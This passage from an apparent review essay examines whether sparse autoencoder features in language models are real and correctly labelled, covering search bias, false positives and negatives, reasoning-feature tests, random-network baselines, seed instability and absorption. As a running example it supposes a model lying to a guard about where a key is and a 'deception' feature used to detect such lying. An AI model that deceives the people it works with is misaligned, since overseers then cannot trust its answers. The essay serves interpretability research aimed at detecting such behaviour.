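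The wording of papers often blurs these distinctions. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% used language that could suggest a higher rung than the method reached. Typically, a paper shows that a concept can be decoded and then says that the model "encodes" it. Language models did most of the classification. The figure falls to 47% if certain phrases are treated as convention, and Joshi and colleagues warn against taking the figure as a sign that the findings are unreliable.

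### The search problem

The discussion so far has ignored that researchers usually select a feature from a large search. Suppose a researcher tests each of an SAE's 16,384 features for a link with deception, using a test with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. About 16 unrelated features will pass by chance. If one genuine deception feature also passes, the researcher will have about 17 candidates, of which one is right. With the 131,072 features in Neuronpedia's collection for one layer of Llama, about 131 would pass by chance.

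An irrelevant feature named beforehand has only a 0.1% chance of passing, so a pass is strong evidence. But among 16,384 irrelevant features, at least one is almost certain to pass. A search is therefore about as likely to find a passing feature in a model with no deception feature as in a model with one, so the likelihood ratio for that finding is close to 1.

The best-known warning comes from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Some spots in the salmon's brain appeared to respond to human emotions because the analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a similar demonstration with BERT. The network had random weights and had learned nothing, yet some components of its activations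 correlated with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences at the conventional 5% significance threshold.

The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. With 16,384 features, a 5% threshold becomes about three in a million, which removes most flukes but also many real features with modest signals. A less strict approach limits the expected share of discoveries that are false. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies one such method to Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The method generates a synthetic copy of each feature that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the answer. A feature counts as a discovery only if it is clearly more useful than its copy. Out of 512 highly active features, 129 passed a test for sentiment, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. This guarantee depends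 on how well a simple bell-curve model describes the features, and it covers only their association with sentiment, not whether Pythia uses them.

A more direct remedy is to test the 17 candidates again on held-out text. Each of the 16 flukes has a 0.1% chance of passing again, so the chance that any of them survives is under 2%. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a strict version, which uses 60% of the text to train the SAE, 20% to select features and the last 20% to judge them. Held-out text doesn't correct for bias, however. A feature for crime fiction will still pass if the deceptive passages in the new text also come from crime fiction, so the new text needs to include honest passages from crime fiction and deceptive passages from other settings.

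*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) distinguishes three stages of evidence for a feature. It calls a feature a "candidate" when it correlates with a concept, "validated" when the link holds on separate data and against matched controls, and "causal" only after it passes intervention tests.

Researchers can also search for a positive result without noticing, by trying several layers, steering strengths or measures of success and reporting the one that worked. Fixing the claim in advance prevents this. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer before seeing the result of any intervention, analysed each set of test data once, and refused to keep raising an intervention's strength until the text changed, since that would have been a search over strengths. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of how to grade descriptions of neurons, extended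 a pilot from 40 neurons to 400. Beforehand, the researchers chose the statistic, wrote down three possible conclusions, and ruled out dropping any neurons afterwards. They also reported the verdict of another planned test, "ranking harm not shown". Researchers who are still looking for ideas don't need such rules, as long as they treat the features they find only as candidates.

### The precedent in neuroscience

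Neuroscientists have had a version of this debate. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe how some researchers in the 1960s and 1970s explained object recognition by pointing to selective neurons, such as cells that respond to faces. Later work focused on the information that many neurons carry together. In one study of the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode which task an animal was doing after excluding every neuron selective for it, so other neurons also carried that information.

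Hu and colleagues draw two distinctions from this history. One is between information that a system represents and information that it uses. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, between forming a representation and using it to produce the output.

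The other distinction is between causal relevance and causal role. A part is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its role is what it contributes to the behaviour, which can be hard to infer from relevance alone. Temporarily silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts the bird's song, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden silencing appears to disturb other circuits that can work without the region once they have adjusted. Language models can also compensate, and much faster. When researchers remove an attention component, later layers sometimes make up for part of the loss within the same run.

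To find a feature's role, researchers need competing explanations that predict different results. Suppose that switching off a feature stops a model from lying to a guard about where a key is. If the feature carries the instruction to mislead, the model should now give the true location. If it carries the true location, the model should name places at random, sometimes including the right one. If the model needs the feature to write fluently, its answers on unrelated subjects should get worse too. All three explanations predict that the lying becomes less reliable, so that result alone doesn't show which is correct.

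Single units can still be important. In a 2020 study of image networks that Hu and colleagues cite, Bau and others found individual units with a recognisable meaning and changed the networks' behaviour by manipulating them. In neuroscience, electrical stimulation of face-selective regions distorts people's perception of faces. An electrode affects many cells, so this is weaker support for single units, but it does show that something selective can also have a causal role in the behaviour. Other work on artificial networks has found that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of its importance for the task. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. Researchers who find a selective unit should check whether the rest of the network can do the computation without it, and if they find a pattern spread over many units, they should check whether a few of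 them would be enough.

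## Whether a feature detects what its label says

A feature can fail to match its label by firing on text that doesn't contain the concept (a *false positive*) or by not firing on text that does (a *false negative*). A feature labelled "deception" gives a false positive if it fires on "Deception Island is near Antarctica", and a false negative if it doesn't fire on a passage where someone puts a key in a drawer and then tells the guard it is in the cupboard.

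False positives make it risky to conclude that the model has registered deception whenever the feature fires, while false negatives make it risky to conclude anything when the feature doesn't fire. A feature that fired on half of all lies and on nothing else would be good evidence that the model registers something about lying, but its failure to fire would be weak evidence of honesty.

Even a low rate of false positives matters if the concept is rare. Suppose 100 passages in a collection of 100,000 are deceptive. A feature that fires on 90% of the deceptive passages and 1% of the honest ones would fire on 90 deceptive passages and 999 honest ones, so only about 8% of the passages it fires on would be deceptive.

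### Why the usual examples hide both errors

Labels usually come from the passages on which a feature is most active. Those passages can't reveal false negatives, because the feature fired on all of them. They also reveal few false positives, because they include only the feature's strongest activations. A feature might respond strongly to con men and weakly to any mention of money, and someone who read only the top twenty passages would miss the response to money.

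*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) explains why testing a label on random new text often fails. Its example is a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of containing neither. On such a sample, the label "Socrates" gets a perfect score because it correctly predicts that the feature never fires. The label "volcanoes" would probably do just as well. Random text has the opposite problem for a feature that fires on nearly every token, because it contains almost no tokens on which the feature doesn't fire.

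Bricken and colleagues partly avoided this by drawing half of their test snippets from across each feature's range of activation strengths. But the feature fired on all of those snippets, so they can't show where it fails to fire on the concept in its label. The other half were chosen at random and will rarely contain the concept if it is rare.

### How often features miss their own concept

To find false negatives, researchers need text that contains the concept, whether or not the feature fires on it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) generated such text with a language model and defined a feature's *sensitivity* as the probability that it fires on text similar to its activating examples.

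For each feature, they collected 15 short passages on which it fired and gave them to GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote ten similar passages. For a feature that fired on the word "watermelon", for example, the model wrote new sentences about watermelons. The sensitivity score is the fraction of new passages on which the feature fired. They left out the feature's label because a bad label would have led GPT-4.1-mini to write irrelevant passages, making a good feature look insensitive.

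They applied this method to an SAE with about a million features, trained on one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well. But of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. Each feature was tested on only ten new passages, so the figures for individual features are rough.

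The generated passages might have failed to activate a feature because they were bad imitations of its real examples. To check, Tian and colleagues had annotators compare passages with the real examples without knowing where each passage came from. The annotators judged 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it. So bad imitation doesn't seem to explain most of the failures.

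The true rate of insensitive features may be higher. The researchers studied only features that fired often enough to supply 15 examples in two million tokens, and that still fired when the surrounding text was cut to ten tokens on either side. These filters excluded 79% of features in the million-feature SAEs, and the features that remained were probably simpler. A feature for deception may well need more than ten tokens of context, since a lie often depends on something said much earlier.

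Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, at 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 in those with about 65,000. One known cause of missed cases is *absorption*, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one on some of the inputs that the general one should detect. For example, a mathematics feature may not fire on algebra because an algebra feature fires instead, which lets the SAE use one feature rather than two.

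Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found another cause in TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features active. A feature just above the cutoff can drop out when someone rewords the text, even if its own strength hardly changes, because another feature overtakes it. In GPT-2, the features closest to the cutoff dropped out of 94% of paraphrases, and those furthest above it dropped out of 0.6%. Allowing more features to be active made this worse for rare features, whose average sensitivity fell from about 0.65 with 32 active features to 0.50 with 128. The size of the SAE made little difference.

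This doesn't fit easily with the results of Tian and colleagues, who found that size mattered and that SAEs with more active features were slightly more sensitive. The type of SAE doesn't explain the difference, because Tian and colleagues found the size effect in all seven types they tested, including TopK. But the largest SAEs that Huang and colleagues trained had only about 12,000 features, and they tested features on paraphrases instead of newly written passages, so the results may not be directly comparable. Their "rare" features were active on 0.5% to 5% of activations. Llama's "deception" feature, at 0.025% of tokens, would have been too rare for them to include.

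Sensitivity compares a feature with its own examples, not with the concept in its label. A feature that fired on every use of the word "deception" and on no actual lies could therefore have a sensitivity of 1. Huang and colleagues add that a low score isn't always a fault, since some features may encode exact wording, which a paraphrase changes.

### The search for reasoning features

Language models often solve hard problems by writing out their reasoning before they answer. Several research groups have looked for the features responsible for this reasoning by comparing each feature's activity on written-out reasoning with its activity on other text. But the two kinds of text also differ in style. Written-out reasoning contains many words such as "wait", "first" and "let's", so a feature that detected only those words would also show a large difference.

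Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features found in this way. They set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

1. It fires reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
2. It does not fire on other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore".
3. It remains stable when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

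The researchers first looked for features that met the first criterion. They took 1,000 passages of up to 64 tokens from a dataset of written-out reasoning and 1,000 from general web text, and recorded each feature's highest strength in every passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The top 100 features had an average d between about 0.7 and 1.0, depending on the model, layer and dataset, which made them good candidates by the usual standard of this research.

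The researchers used two reasoning datasets, one of difficult mathematics problems and one of general questions. In the Gemma 3 models, the two datasets' top-100 lists for the same layer shared only 11 to 32 features. If the method were finding features for reasoning in general, one would expect more overlap, although the two kinds of problem might call for different kinds of reasoning.

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that most activated each candidate feature and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting three tokens at the start of a 64-token passage or scattering them through it, and kept the result with the largest effect. A feature counted as responding if the insertion raised its activity by a d of at least 0.2.

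In each of the 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded. The range was 43% to 96% in eight further combinations, which included older models and other ways of ranking features. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the insertions raised the candidates' average strength from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so much of the match in averages comes from a few very active features.

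The size of the effect also varied widely between models. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 66 of the 100 candidates responded strongly to the inserted tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, only one or two did, and most other responses were weak. A feature that responds weakly to "therefore" may mostly track something else.

The third test covered features that had not responded to inserted tokens. The researchers took up to 20 from each combination and gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro the passages and tokens that activated them. Gemini described what each feature seemed to detect, then wrote two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that fitted the description and should activate the feature. The other was a paraphrase of real reasoning that kept the meaning but should not activate it. The researchers ran each text through the model under study and measured the feature's activation. A text without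 reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature at more than half of its highest strength on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if activation stayed below 5% of that strength. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

None of the 248 features in the main experiments passed, nor did any in the eight further combinations. One feature in Gemma 3 4B had been active on passages in which the model planned an answer. It also fired on directions for tourists visiting a ruined temple, who "first need to" cross a jungle. Another feature fired on instructions for packing china, apparently because they said to wrap the plates "separately". A third had been active on a worked subtraction about a girl who gives away four of her seven stickers, but it stopped firing when Gemini rewrote the problem without "I need to" and similar phrases. According to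 Gemini, these features detected the language of step-by-step planning, whatever the subject.

### Why an SAE might keep the cue and lose the reasoning

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this result. In their simplified model, an activation produced by reasoning has two parts. The first is a cue such as "wait", which always points in the same direction with strength a. The second is everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as the subject, wording and order of steps. It has total size b, spread randomly and evenly over n other directions.

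The penalty on feature strength in an SAE's loss has a simple effect here. It reduces every strength by λ/2 and sets to zero any that were smaller than that. The cue loses a little and survives. The varied part consists of many small strengths, each typically about b/√n, and most of them fall below the threshold. The theorem puts a limit on how much of this part survives on average, measured as the sum of the squared strengths:

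surviving amount ≤ b² √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8. If the varied part covers 100 directions, u is 2 and at most about 5% of that part remains. With 400 directions, u is 4 and less than 0.01% remains. This loss occurs even though the SAE in this model has a feature for every direction it needs. The researchers prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features.

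The theorem shows that an SAE can lose reasoning in this way, but whether it does depends on the assumption that everything in reasoning except the cue is random variation, with no direction that all reasoning shares. If there were a shared direction, such as one active whenever a model revised a plan, the same mathematics would predict that the SAE keeps it, just as it keeps "wait". The theorem is best read as motivation for the experiments, which is how Ma and colleagues present it.

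### How much the reasoning study shows

The experiments are strong evidence that a feature shouldn't be called a reasoning feature just because it is much more active on reasoning text than on other text. They are weaker evidence that no reasoning features exist.

A feature could fail these strict criteria and still carry information about reasoning. For example, a feature that responded both to "therefore" and to real deductions would fail the second criterion. The researchers accept that such mixed features may exist, and that information about reasoning may be spread over many features, none of which would pass alone.

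Some of the counterexamples are debatable too. Instructions for packing china in a sensible order describe a plan, and planning is arguably a kind of reasoning. Some of Gemini's paraphrases seem to have lost the reasoning they were supposed to preserve. One lists ways machine learning helps healthcare and reads like a brochure, so a real reasoning feature should not activate on it. Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and made the final judgment on each feature, so a mistake about what counts as reasoning would have affected both.

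It is also unclear how many good features would pass ten rounds of a determined search for exceptions. Running the same procedure on features with undisputed labels, such as the one for Arabic script, would be a useful control. The failure of every reasoning candidate would be very informative if most of these features passed, but it would provide little evidence about reasoning in particular if most of them failed too.

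Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with the three top-ranked features from one layer, adding each feature's direction at twice its highest strength on reasoning text. They measured accuracy on AIME (a mathematics competition) and GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions).

| Feature added | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
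| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Their abstract describes these changes as minimal, which is true only of feature 578. Feature 1053 cut the GPQA score by almost two thirds, to 13.6%. Guessing would score about 25% on GPQA's four-option questions, so the lower score suggests that the steered model often failed to give a usable answer. That looks more like general damage from a very strong intervention than a specific effect on reasoning. The researchers compared steered runs only with unsteered ones. Also testing a random direction of the same size would have helped distinguish general damage from a specific effect. Without that test, the table is poor evidence either for or against a link between these features and reasoning.

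Later work suggests that training SAEs on one token at a time may be part of the problem. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. They give the example that a backtracking feature should fire on "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which doesn't contain "wait", but not on "Please wait by the entrance". After they removed such cues from reasoning text, one of their SAEs still detected 66% of the backtracking, while two SAEs trained on single tokens detected less than 5%. Judging these detectors also requires their false-alarm rates, and detecting backtracking is not the same as representing reasoning in general. Still, the result weakens the argument that SAEs can detect only the cues.

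### A coffee feature that fires on coffins

Labels can also be wrong for much simpler concepts. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined features from Llama 3.1 8B that another language model had labeled. One feature in layer 29 was labeled "references to coffee" but fired on the token "coff", and therefore on "coffin" as well as "coffee". When the researchers suppressed it and asked the model to continue a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" where it had written "coffin". The label was wrong even though the feature was consistent in what it detected and what it did.

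Several features did not match their labels. A feature labelled as being about Morocco also fired on "morsel" and "morals". One labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" fired on text about a photographer adjusting the exposure of a picture. Another, labelled as being about drinks, particularly wine and coffee, did not fire on the word "coffee" by itself but did fire on "cup of poison". A feature labelled as being about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

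Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between features. Layer 18 had five features with labels about coffee, including one for café culture and one for coffee's cultural significance. The researchers chose ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for café culture, and measured how strongly every feature responded to every term. The features did not reliably respond most strongly to the terms chosen for their labels. Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but fired on different parts of the same text.

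Other features matched their labels well. One of the five in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", fired on coffee in English, German and Japanese. Its activity also increased steadily across four sets of sentences, the first unrelated to coffee and the last directly about it. But it missed some terms, such as "ristretto" and "portafilter".

Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so the study doesn't show how common bad labels are. They argue that even a few easily found failures should cause concern if a method is meant for safety-critical use. That seems right for anyone who plans to rely on labels without checking them. The study is more encouraging for someone examining a single feature, because typing in a sentence about a coffin is enough to expose the error.

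### What a good label test includes

A label test should separate the concept from its usual setting, so a test of Llama's "deception" feature needs honest crime stories and everyday lies too. Suppose the feature fires on 90% of deceptive crime passages, 85% of honest crime passages, 5% of deceptive everyday passages and 2% of honest everyday ones. A test that compared only the first group with the last would make the label look accurate, at 90% against 2%. The other two groups show that the feature detects crime stories rather than deception.

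The passages should be based on the concept, not only on the feature's own examples, so that they include forms of deception the feature may never have responded to. The two error rates should be reported separately, because a single accuracy figure can be high when a rare feature hardly ever fires. If a language model writes the passages, people who don't know what the feature did should check that each one contains or lacks the concept as intended.

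The test should cover how strongly a feature fires as well as whether it fires. Zhang and Wang show a language model three passages, one each from the low, middle and high parts of a feature's range, and ask it to rank them by activation using only the label. Guessing would put all three in the right order one time in six. They checked the method on 80 artificial features by pairing each correct label with a false one that swapped high and middle activity. The correct label scored higher on the ranking test in all 80 cases, but in at most 22 on tests based only on whether a feature fires.

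On the ranking test, labels from more than 600 SAEs gave the right order a little over 60% of the time. Labels for the features that contributed most to the total activation did slightly worse than the rest, at 61.8% compared with 64.1%. The difference is small, but a good average score for an SAE doesn't show that the labels of its most active features are reliable.

A feature that fails such a test may only need a new label. "Fires on the letters *coff*" would accurately describe the feature in layer 29, and "step-by-step planning language" may be accurate for some of the features that Ma and colleagues rejected. But Gemini proposed those descriptions after seeing which texts had activated the features, so they are also guesses until someone tests them on new text. Even a high score on a label test doesn't show that the feature reflects something the model has learned, because features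 from a network with random weights can also score well.

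## Whether a feature belongs to the model or to the method that found it

A well-labelled feature could reflect the input text or an accident of the SAE's training, rather than anything the model learned. Researchers can check whether the feature comes from the text by randomising the network's weights, and whether it is an accident of training by training another SAE.

### Features from random networks

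In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of them. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the average and spread of each weight matrix. In another, they kept the trained input and output token vectors and randomised everything else. A third version was the model before training. As a control, they ran the trained model with a new random vector each time a token appeared, even if the token was repeated.

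Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE, then used each description to judge which highlighted tokens really activated the feature. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

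A likely reason is that a random network still receives real text. The word "coffee" enters it as the same vector every time, and the random layers turn that vector into another fairly consistent one, which an SAE can learn to detect. The label "the word *coffee*" is accurate, although the network has learned nothing about coffee. The control removes this consistency. Heap and colleagues also found that features from randomised networks tended to fire on only one or a few different tokens at any layer depth, whereas features from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

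A good label score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything, especially if the feature detects a single word. Researchers can check this by running the same search and label test on a randomised copy of the model. If the copy yields an equally good "deception" feature, the search has probably found words such as "lied" and "fraud". A feature that fires on lies told without those words, and that has no equivalent in the copy, is much better evidence of learning. Heap and colleagues think that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, and that average scores fail to pick them out. Their study doesn't show that most features of trained models are artifacts.

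### Training the same SAE twice

An SAE starts with random weights, and training adjusts them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights.

To compare two SAEs, they paired each feature in one with a feature in the other to maximize total similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They did the pairing once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

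Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, and the two shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 30%. After training seven more SAEs on Pythia, they found that about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1, but its cosine similarity with its partner in a second SAE was only 0.10.

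The share of recurring features depends heavily on how researchers train the SAE. It fell when Paulo and Belrose gave the SAE more features or allowed more to be active at once, and rose with longer training. Agreement was higher among SAEs trained with the older penalty on feature strength than among TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of small SAEs with this penalty on GPT-2 had found more than 90% agreement.

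Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, used a similarly strict standard and found that under 2% of features agreed across three seeds in Pythia 70M. Adding a penalty on large weights raised this to about 35% of the surviving features. But most features did not survive, and in one SAE only 1,699 of 16,384 remained usable. Jedryszek and Crook suspect much of the improvement came from having fewer features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, are more optimistic. With suitable design choices, their TopK SAEs reached a consistency score of about 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement.

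Agreement between public SAEs can also be misleading. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Similar features in different layers of that collection are therefore not independent discoveries.

### Stable regions and unstable features

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few features were close to the average. Many recurred in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

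Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the SAE's reconstruction and passed the result back to GPT-2. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features fire less often. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while labels for stable features more often described phrases and meanings.

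However, the unstable features' directions together spanned much the same *subspace* of activation space in every SAE, so the features were not just noise. A subspace is the set of all points that can be reached by combining a given set of directions, such as a plane inside a three-dimensional room.

Two SAEs can describe the same plane without sharing any features. Suppose the activations for some topic spread evenly over a plane, and one SAE covers it with three directions 120 degrees apart, while a second uses the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees. Each direction in the first SAE is then 60 degrees from the nearest one in the second, a cosine of 0.5. None of the features match, although either set can reconstruct every point in the plane.

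In that situation, a claim about the plane would hold for both SAEs, but a claim that the model has a *unit* pointing in one of the six directions would not. Someone who wants to cite a single feature can train a few more SAEs and check whether a close match recurs. If no match recurs, the feature might still carry real information, but the researcher should describe the region and not the individual direction. Recurrence makes it unlikely that the feature is an accident of the seed, but it doesn't show that the model learned the feature, because a feature for the word "coffee" would probably recur in SAEs trained on a random network as well.

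### Splitting and absorption

The size of an SAE also affects which features it contains. In *feature splitting*, a single feature in a small SAE corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Bricken and colleagues saw a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three features, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting and absorption by having Google's Gemma 2 2B name the first letter of a word, a task with undisputed answers. They gave the model prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and looked for features that tracked each letter. In one SAE, the letter L had two features, one for lower case and one for upper case. The split does little harm if researchers notice both features, but anyone who tested only one would conclude that the model registers L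 about half as well as it does.

Absorption is harder to notice. Feature 6510 in one layer-3 SAE appeared to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that were correct with the share of S-words it detected, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not fire on "short", which Gemma could spell. Feature 1085 fired on "short" and its variants instead.

Chanin and colleagues checked whether feature 1085 also carried the information about the first letter. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect a property in the activations, and used its direction to represent "starts with S". Feature 1085 pointed only slightly that way, with a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of the figure for feature 6510. But it fired about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 did on other S-words, so it contributed a similar amount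 of the S direction. Removing feature 1085 sharply reduced Gemma's preference for the correct letter. When they took the S direction out of the feature first, removing the rest had no significant effect.

Training favours this arrangement because it lowers the penalty on feature strength without making the reconstruction worse. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length one, both present at strength 1 when the word is "short". An SAE with a separate feature for each direction has a total strength of 2 on that word. If the second feature points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the whole activation alone at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The first feature then has to stay off on "short", which its encoder can achieve by subtracting the "short" direction from the S direction. This gives 1 − 1 = 0 on "short" and leaves the feature working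 on every other S-word.

Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this result for any pair of concepts in which one always implies the other. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Letter features in SAEs with few active features per token seldom fired wrongly but missed many words, while those in SAEs with many active features did the reverse. A feature's false negatives can therefore come from the SAE even when the model represents the concept. For example, a "deception" feature might fail to fire on a fraudulent email because a feature for fraudulent emails had absorbed it.

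### Whether there is a correct set of units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether an SAE of some size would find the model's true units. Researchers could hope for this if large SAEs only divided the features of small ones more finely. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further.

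*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tests whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds a complete set of features by adding features from larger SAEs to smaller ones, mostly using SAEs trained on GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 features. If adding a feature improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and the added feature duplicated it. Both cases were common. An SAE with 1,536 features had 657 with no close match in the SAE half its size. One of them fired on "make sure", and the smaller SAE's reconstruction was noticeably worse on text where that feature was active.

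Larger SAEs also merged concepts. Imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, two of which fire for a blue square. A larger one can learn nine, one for each combination, so that only one fires at a time. Training for sparsity favours the nine-feature solution even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

Leask and colleagues looked for such merged features by training a second SAE, or meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, German things, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the decoder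 directions, so the original features may contain something their parts leave out. The study also doesn't show that GPT-2 computes with the parts rather than the original features.

Merging is the more worrying of the two results for claims about capabilities. A large enough SAE could combine separate directions for people, secrets and gain into a feature that seems to represent a sophisticated concept, such as "a person conceals a fact in order to gain something", even if the model never combines them. This explanation would be less likely if a smaller SAE also contained the feature, or if later layers responded to the combination and not just to its parts.

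### Toy models with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare an SAE against. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, avoided this problem by using a tiny artificial network that compresses 32 known input features into eight numbers and then reconstructs them. The network learned to keep 22 features and drop the ten least important. Bal trained two TopK SAEs on the eight numbers, one that worked well and one with a deliberately poor setting. A known feature counted as recovered if some decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it.

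By this standard, the good SAE recovered all 22 known features and the poor one recovered 18. Bal then presented each known feature by itself and checked whether its matching SAE feature fired. In the good SAE, two of the 22 matching features never fired, although their cosines were above 0.999. In the poor SAE, three of the 18 never fired. Setting such a feature to zero can't change the network's output, because the feature is already zero.

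All five cases had the same cause. The network had stored two known features as opposite directions along one line, which saves space if they rarely occur together. The SAE learned a single direction for that line, and its encoder can fire only for the positive side. That direction matches both known features almost perfectly if the sign is ignored, but it detects only one of them. It can still be used to produce the other. When Bal forced one of these SAE features to a negative value, the output for the undetected feature rose by 310 times the average change in the other outputs.

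Taking the sign into account would have exposed all five false matches, so the result is partly a criticism of counting matches while ignoring sign. Most of the other good matches had the expected effect. In the good SAE, setting a matched feature to zero typically changed the intended output over 100 times as much as the other outputs. Closer matches there also tended to have more specific effects, with a correlation of 0.86. In the poor SAE, where a check was most needed, the correlation was only 0.47.

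Bal ran a similar check on a public SAE for GPT-2, using example sentences for 83 concepts. Only seven concepts had a match even at a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those matches never fired on its concept. A single SAE feature was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often a matched feature fails to fire on its concept, but they suggest an easy precaution before relying on a feature's direction, which is to run text containing the concept through the model and see whether the feature fires.

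### The case for native neurons

These problems arise because the SAE is a separate network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers may not need an SAE. Cammarata helped find some of the early evidence for superposition, but now believes, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread that evidence and that a network's own neurons are mostly understandable.

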